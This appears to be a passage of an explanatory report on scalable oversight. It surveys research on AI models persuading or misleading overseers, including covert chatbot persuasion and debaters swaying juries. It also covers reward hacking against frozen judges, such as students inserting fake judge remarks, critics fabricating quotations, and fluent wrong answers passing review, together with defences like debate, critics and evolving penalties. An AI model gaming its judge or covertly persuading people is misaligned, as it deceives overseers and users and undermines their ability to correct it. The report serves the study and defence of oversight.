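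People were also very bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. This is probably the most worrying result for oversight, because recognizing false claims is a large part of an overseer's job.

Limiting how much and how quickly a student may write would be an easy precaution, but it would only bring an AI system down to the level of a very good human debater, and it might cut true information the overseer needs.

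Persuasiveness also varies between models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and the Claude models were the most persuasive of the seven. A result about one student model may therefore not hold for another, even with the same overseers.

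### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A field experiment gives much less cause for alarm. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had 3,160 Americans use a general-purpose chatbot. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

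Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7). One open conversation changed it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

The covert version had few opportunities to persuade, since the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations and 40% of the participants in that group never saw it mentioned. But this explains only part of the difference. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who received the covert arguments, the effect was about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. The covert remarks were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation that mentioned the policy, compared with 212 in the open one. People who had more of these conversations were no more persuaded.

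An overseer's position is closer to that of someone in the open conversation. Most chatbot users were protected because there were few openings to persuade them, since a user may never raise the subject of basic income. An overseer lacks that protection because they have to read the student's answer to every question they judge, often with an argument for it.

The covert result is more relevant to slow changes in an overseer's standards. It suggests that if the coding agent kept slipping in scattered remarks that rounding should favor the shop, they would have little effect on a reviewer. This is only mildly reassuring, because a reviewer may see hundreds of refund changes from one agent, all touching on the same point.

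### From political opinions to correct answers

Some differences between politics and answer checking suggest that the political results overstate the risk. A reviewer can run the refund code and see if the amount is wrong, but there is no similar way to check whether a country should adopt a basic income. The people in the political experiments also were not asked to find errors and were not paid for resisting bad arguments.

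Other differences could make overseers easier to persuade than the people in these studies. People often have views on policy that they want to defend, but a non-expert checking a specialised answer may have no view. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4). A student model may also learn what its overseers accept from thousands of rewards during training, while the persuaders in these studies met strangers and had only a prompt or some practice.

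Even paying evaluators more for correct judgments may not help much. Both Wen et al. and Recchia et al. did this, but wrong answers still misled their evaluators.

The numbers aren't directly comparable either. A 13-point shift on an agreement scale doesn't mean that 13% of labels would change, because the share that changes depends on how many people are close to the line between yes and no. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the open conversation moved people by only about half a point on a five-point scale, but yes/no support changed by 21 percentage points.

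Persuasion also wears off, but usually too late to help with labels, because a label given just after the conversation stays in the training data. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An overseer who set doubtful cases aside and judged them later might make fewer mistakes due to persuasion. The refund reviewer did something similar by waiting a week, although nobody seems to have tested whether such a delay helps.

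The political experiments therefore show that current AI systems can change many people's minds in 15 minutes. The experiments by Wen and by Liu, though much smaller, are better evidence of how often such persuasion makes an overseer accept a wrong answer.

### Are small models easier to sway than people?

Researchers could add persuasion to a weak-to-strong experiment by letting the small model read the student's arguments before labeling. How much this would tell them about people depends on whether the same arguments persuade both people and the small model.

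Two results suggest that some of what works on an automated judge also works on a human one. Liu and colleagues selected their debates by testing them on models, and those debates then swayed people. Wen and colleagues' student models learned from reward models and simple tests, and then misled people.

Speaking order also affects both people and small models, but it affects small models more. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, two of the three open models in Carro and colleagues' experiment, were about 40 points more accurate when the true side spoke first. For the people in the detective study, the difference was 22 points. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but it is consistent with other signs that small judges handle long exchanges poorly.

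Small models may also accept answers too readily. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of solutions to mathematics and reasoning problems. Accepting a wrong solution accounted for 60% to 65% of the three best judges' mistakes. That share depends partly on how many of the solutions were wrong, but it means a student could benefit from a small judge's errors without any special skill at persuasion.

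Some weaknesses seem unique to models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a student trained without an opponent started adding remarks like "The judge is convinced" to its answers. A person would probably find that odd rather than persuasive.

Models may resist persuasion better than people when they already know the facts. In Carro and colleagues' consultancy sessions, 18 of the 41 people who started with the right answer gave it up, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell by only about eight points. But in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and colleagues, neither the human nor the model judges could read the text they were asked about, and the humans were more accurate in every format, including consultancy.

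There is no general ranking of people and small models as overseers. A small model that accepts bare assertions or favors whichever side speaks first will make oversight look more fragile than it is with people, while one that already knows the answers will make it look more robust. An experimenter can find out which applies by showing people and the model the same persuasive wrong answers and comparing which ones each accepts.

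### Does questioning expose lies?

An adaptive overseer can question a student, which is the most obvious reply to the worry about persuasion. A liar has to keep their answers consistent, and some participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment found the right answer by getting GPT-3.5 to contradict itself.

Consultancy directly tests whether an overseer can be misled, since the judge may question an adviser who often defends the wrong answer. Judges have done poorly in this setup. In Rahman and colleagues' study of claims about COVID-19, judges who began with the right answer kept it only about half the time when the consultant argued against it.

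Training may also remove the contradictions that questioning is meant to find. Before training, the arguments from Wen and colleagues' reading model sometimes supported one answer at the start and the other at the end, which made its errors easy to catch. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The evaluators couldn't question the model, so the experiment didn't test questioning, but a false account is harder to expose when it is consistent.

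A reviewer's questions are more useful when something other than the student model can answer them. For the refund code, that could be a test on an order with a voucher, a colleague in the payments team, or an opposing AI system rewarded for finding the bug. Even then, the reviewer has to think of the right test. In Wen and colleagues' study, programming students wrote and ran their own tests, and the faulty programs often passed.

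The fixed labeler's immunity to persuasion and deception therefore still matters when human overseers can question the student. A human overseer who only talks to the student may do worse than one who never interacts with it, while an overseer who can independently check what it says may do much better than either.

### Juries

Another reply is to use several judges. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. They argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce this risk, but warn that a majority vote preserves errors that most jurors share.

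A calculation shows why shared errors are a problem. Suppose each juror judges independently and is right 55% of the time. If the dishonest side adopts a style that lowers every juror's accuracy by 8.6 points, the size of the shift in the detective study, each juror is right only 46.4% of the time.

| Judges | Right before | Right after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 55.0% | 46.4% | 8.6 points |
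| Majority of three | 57.5% | 44.6% | 12.9 points |
| Majority of seven | 60.8% | 42.2% | 18.6 points |

A larger jury is more accurate if each juror is right more than half the time, but less accurate if the rhetoric pushes jurors' accuracy below half. Adding jurors averages out errors that differ between them but magnifies a weakness they all share. The real effect would be smaller if some jurors resisted the rhetoric, which is the argument for choosing jurors with different weaknesses.

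Carro and colleagues tested some of this. Majority votes seemed to help people, but three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 voting together gained little from a debate (50.5% accuracy before and 53.8% after, not a significant difference). Requiring three copies to discuss the case and agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

The copies tended to give in to the majority. In three-judge panels that didn't have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answer during the discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panels had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. Minority judges who were right gave way somewhat more often than those who were wrong.

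Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, whereas panels of seven identical models got slightly worse. The researchers formed the diverse panels from five different commercial models and also gave each judge a different demographic profile, so it is unclear which of these differences helped. In the diverse panels, judges in a wrong minority changed their answers more often than judges in a correct one. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference to its final accuracy.

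In weak-to-strong experiments, running one small model seven times wouldn't reproduce a human jury. Seven different models would come closer, but they might still share weaknesses, since the mistakes of capable models overlap. People might share different ones, so a jury of both people and models could in principle compensate for more of these weaknesses. But when Carro and colleagues had people discuss debates with two language models, the people's accuracy rose only from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

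Another approach is to give people narrower questions to judge. The UK AI Security Institute post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes systematic human error as a weak point of debate and discusses protocol changes that might partly reduce it. In the designs it considers, a large question is repeatedly split into smaller ones, and people answer only those that aren't split further. A narrow question, such as whether one particular refund is correct, leaves less room for rhetoric, but people who share a misconception about vouchers may still get it wrong.

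The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiments argued for the statements they were given, without any training on the juries' earlier verdicts. A student trained against a jury would be rewarded for whatever convinced most of the jurors, so it would tend to find the weaknesses they share.

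## Training a student against a judge that never changes

A student can learn what convinces its judges only if training rewards it based on their verdicts. Standard weak-to-strong experiments do not do this. Even the reward-modeling task does not include training a chatbot to score well with the resulting reward model. Burns and colleagues wrote that they had not studied the reinforcement learning step, and left open whether a reward model trained on weak labels would remain reliable during it.

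### Learning from labels and learning from approval

A student trained on a finished set of labels learns to match the label f(x) that the supervisor gave each item x. In reinforcement learning, the student writes an answer y, a judge gives the answer a score J(x, y), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Both f and J can be small models with fixed parameters, but their mistakes have different effects. Suppose a judge wrongly approves one program in 100. In a finished dataset, 1% of the labels are wrong for this reason, however long the student trains. In reinforcement learning, the student can learn to write that kind of program every time, so the judge's error rate on the student's work can rise from 1% towards 100% even though the judge has not changed.

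Students can also get worse while learning from labels fixed before training, as they begin to copy the supervisor's errors. On Burns and colleagues' language tasks, stopping training when the student performed best would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by 15 percentage points. Even a student that copied every label would be about as accurate as its supervisor on similar items, but a student trained by reinforcement learning can fall below that level.

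The contrast is less sharp for methods that train a chatbot directly on a finished set of comparisons, without a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that these chatbots also improve and then get worse as training moves them away from the starting model. A likely reason is that the chatbot drifts towards responses unlike any that people compared.

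### How reward hacking works

Reward hacking means that a model in training earns a rising score by exploiting the judge's errors while its real performance stalls or falls. In reinforcement learning, it typically develops like this:

1. The student writes several answers to the same question.
2. The judge scores each answer.
3. Training compares each score with the average for that question and makes the above-average answers more likely.
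4. If a wrong answer fooled the judge, training reinforces whatever features that answer had, such as a confident tone.
5. The student's next answers have more of those features, the judge approves them again, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the judge gives four answers scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, and only the second is correct. The average is 0.6, so training reinforces the first answer, which is wrong, by 0.3 and the correct one by 0.2.

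Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small students on grade-school mathematics against several frozen judges. The judges received each problem and solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for a student with half a billion parameters after 150 training steps.

| Judge | Student's accuracy | Share of answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
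| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |

The student trained against the weakest judge ended up giving almost entirely wrong answers, and the judge approved nearly all of them. When Wang rewarded the same student for correct answers instead, its accuracy hardly changed, so the judges don't explain why it failed to improve. They do seem to have caused its accuracy to collapse. A larger student, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 points from training on correct answers, but no judge raised its average accuracy by more than 4 points at any stage.

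Most of the wrong answers that the judges accepted were fluent. In one problem, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The larger student worked out each number correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the best judge accepted the answer.

Wang also asked whether hacking depends on the judge's quality or on the gap between judge and student. In one planned comparison, hacking began sooner in the pair whose judge had the larger advantage over its student but was weaker in absolute terms. This suggests that the judge's quality matters more than the gap, but 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as their students.

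Equally accurate judges can also differ in how easily students learn to evade them. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), four judges did about equally well on a fixed test before training, but the more capable ones were harder to evade once students trained against them. A small model as accurate as a person may therefore be much easier or harder to hack than that person.

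### The rise and fall of the true reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to fit formulas to this pattern. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters provided the labels instead. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, then optimized a student against these smaller models. The "true" reward is the score that the large model gave the student.

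They measured how far the student had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same responses. If d is the square root of the divergence between the student and its starting model, the true reward after reinforcement learning is approximately

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

They also tried best-of-n sampling, in which the starting model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The formula is then

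R(d) = d(α − βd)

In both formulas, α describes the initial gain and β how strongly the reward model's errors pull the result down. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the formula for reinforcement learning gives:

| Distance d | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.36 | 1.23 | 0.62 | −0.89 |

The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), or about 2.7 here. Beyond a distance of about 7.4, the student is worse than the model it started from. The smaller reward model's score typically keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would not notice the decline.

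Larger reward models had a smaller β. In this example, lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak out to a distance of 4.5 and raises its height to 1.8. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but in these experiments the penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the result at a given distance from that model.

The formulas treat the large model's scores as correct by definition, so they don't account for the danger that people may approve responses that only look good. Gao and colleagues also warned that the formulas may fail for models capable enough to deliberately manipulate the reward model.

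More recent work shows how much the labels themselves limit the gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Training further from the starting model stops helping once K passes roughly log M. More labels help slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%. The proof assumes that the overseer chooses what to compare without knowing how good the responses are. Someone who picks comparisons after seeing what the student has learned to do is outside the theorem, and Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work.

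### Debate training with a frozen judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), is the most detailed test of debate as a defence against reward hacking. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the reward. The student was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for school students. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself, and the student started slightly below that but soon overtook it.

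In the baseline, the student wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. The researchers ran the judge eight times per solution, and the student's reward, r, was the share of approvals. In the debate version, the same student model also played a critic, which attacked the solution before the judge voted and received a reward of 1 − r. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure results, except in a third version that rewarded the student directly for matching them.

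The Matthews correlation coefficient measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, where 1 means they always match and 0 means they are no better than chance. In the baseline, this correlation fell steadily, and the student's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer, and the student's accuracy stayed near its peak.

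| Training | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the baseline and training on correct answers, which the researchers report as a PGR of 45%. They measure from the baseline student, whereas PGR is usually measured from the supervisor. With Burns and colleagues' formula, which would start from the judge's own 66.7%, PGR is about 0.56 without a critic and 0.76 with one. So even the student that hacked its judge had first become clearly better than the judge at the task.

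These figures come from the best point in each run, which the researchers could find only because they had the correct answers. The ceiling also comes from a single run. The stability after the peak is more useful, because developers who can't check the answers won't know when to stop training.

The baseline student's methods were crude. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained fake remarks from the judge or a critic. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's parameters hadn't changed, but the student had learned to write answers that the judge checked less thoroughly.

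A trick that works on the judge also carries over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. Rewards from the judge differed much less between training problems and new ones than rewards based on correct answers did. The researchers suggest that the judge may have the same weaknesses on every question, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics.

Two further tests support the case for debate. When the researchers weakened the judge by not letting it reason at length, the student began hacking it sooner, but letting the student reply to the critic nearly restored the accuracy reached with the normal judge and one critique. When they told the student to give wrong answers, training with a critic still brought it to about the usual peak accuracy, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge. But a student told to give wrong answers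 is a milder test than a model that has learned to deceive.

### When the critic exploits the judge

Debate can also reward the critic for exploiting the judge. In the DeepMind team's first attempts, the critiques grew longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favored long arguments. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. This kept the game balanced but prevented the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. They think that without such limits, a critic trained through debate will probably exploit the judge by default.

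The limits did not make the critic honest. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded it for winning, so it learned to attack nearly every solution. It also made up quotations when the judge was weakened.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, saw a critic come to dominate more completely. They trained the open model Qwen3-30B on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer format, it first called the solution correct, then condemned it in the final turn, when the student could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the judge was rejecting more and more correct solutions, though this happened more slowly with a stronger judge.

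Even so, the student's accuracy kept rising, and with the weak judge it ended between the accuracies from consultancy and from training on correct answers. This can happen because training compares answers to the same problem. A judge that accepts 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones is far too harsh, but it still gives correct solutions higher reward on average. Critics who make a judge reject too much may therefore do less damage than students who make it accept too much, as long as the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones.

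The results come from one random seed, and the researchers say they put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. The DeepMind team points out that the starting model could already solve most of these problems, so it had little left to learn. The length limits may matter too, since Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens per turn, roughly four times the longest critique in the DeepMind experiment.

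It is also unclear whether the critic needs to learn. The DeepMind team's early trials with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline. But in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) found that a round of criticism was enough to stop a student's accuracy from falling as they selected its answers more heavily for the judge's approval. Optimizing the critic as well added no significant gain. They used only ten programming problems and selected among answers instead of training the model.

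### What an adaptive overseer could do

A human overseer watching one of these runs could notice the pattern, change the rule, collect new labels, or stop the training. Researchers have tested versions of each, mostly using models instead of human overseers.

Some patterns are easy to spot, and anyone who read ten of the DeepMind baseline's later answers would have seen the fake remarks from the judge. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used a frozen reward model to train a model to write stories. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In a counseling task, the share of replies starting with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%.

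Their method, Dynalize, automates both the noticing and the change of rule. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the student's recent responses along with their scores. If it finds a bad habit that the reward model seems to encourage, it writes a rule against it. A smaller model then checks every new response, and the reward becomes

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of rules broken

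The method drops a rule once the student stops breaking it. The researchers measured quality on separate benchmarks:

| | Counseling, best → final | Stories, best → final |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model alone | 3.69 → 3.37 | 58.9 → 54.8 |
| With changing penalties | 3.92 → 3.80 | 62.1 → 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peak and prevented most of the later decline. But the model that wrote the rules was large and capable, so the experiment doesn't show that a weak supervisor could do the same. The method also detects a habit only after it appears in several responses. Wang's fluent wrong solutions would be harder to catch this way because they were about as long as the others and had no telltale phrase, so an overseer would have to check the arithmetic.

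Other methods learn to recognize exploitation. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to find weaknesses in a frozen reward model and another to detect responses that exploit them, using the reward model's internal activations. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a flat penalty for each detected hack let real performance recover and keep improving, but the detection depended on some access to the ground truth.

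Collecting new labels is the remedy that developers already use in iterated feedback. Gao and colleagues calculated what it should achieve if a developer splits the same total distance into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each:

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the earlier example, a student that travels a distance of 6 in one round ends with a true reward of 0.62. If it travels that distance in two rounds of 3, it ends with 2.70. The second figure holds only if α and β stay the same from round to round and the distances add up.

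*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, a later test with small models, reports that hacking decreased over four rounds, but most methods gained little after the third, and some hacking always remained. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. Restarting the student from its original version each round was safest, because a student that continued from its last version often failed to recover from early hacking. An overseer who notices a problem late may therefore have to discard the trained student as well as correct the judge.

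New labels may also fix only the weaknesses the overseer already knows about. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 comparisons aimed at the habits they had found and retrained their reward model. Its accuracy on test comparisons rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%, and a new student also hacked it, mostly in different ways.

To stop training in time, developers need some sign that quality has peaked. An overseer could periodically check a few answers thoroughly, but this works only if someone can establish whether those answers are correct. Aouad and colleagues' result suggests stopping when the KL divergence reaches about the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which doesn't require knowing any correct answers. But the exact limit also depends on how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, which developers don't know.

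The DeepMind team expects debate to scale better than updating the reward model because debate uses the student to help the judge. A critic drawn from the student improves as the student does, whereas a person who writes new labels or rules has to find each new error alone. This is a good reason to prefer debate for errors that people can't find unaided, but the team didn't compare the two approaches, and a more capable critic may also get better at misleading the judge. Developers could combine the approaches by showing people the critic's objections when they relabel the student's answers.

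### Which way a frozen judge errs

In reinforcement learning, a frozen judge understates how well an overseer who watches the run would do. Wang's weakest judge approved every answer from a student that was right 2% of the time. A person who checked a handful of answers during training would have ended the experiment long before that point.

Making the labels in advance biases the results in the opposite direction. The student can't influence finished labels, so the standard weak-to-strong experiment contains no reward hacking. Its results are therefore too optimistic about any human overseer whose approval the student is trained to win.

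A frozen judge is a more pessimistic stand-in for human overseers when people would notice the errors it misses. People would notice "galactic", but the programming students in Wen and colleagues' study accepted more faulty programs after the model was trained, even though they ran their own tests. For such errors, a frozen judge may represent people fairly accurately.

How often the overseer collects new labels also matters. Developers usually train against a reward model that stays frozen between updates, so an experiment with a frozen judge matches their procedure during those periods. In Wang's experiment, the share of the smaller student's wrong answers that the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted rose from 45% to more than 70% within about 20 training steps. An overseer who collects new labels once a week could easily be too late to prevent this.
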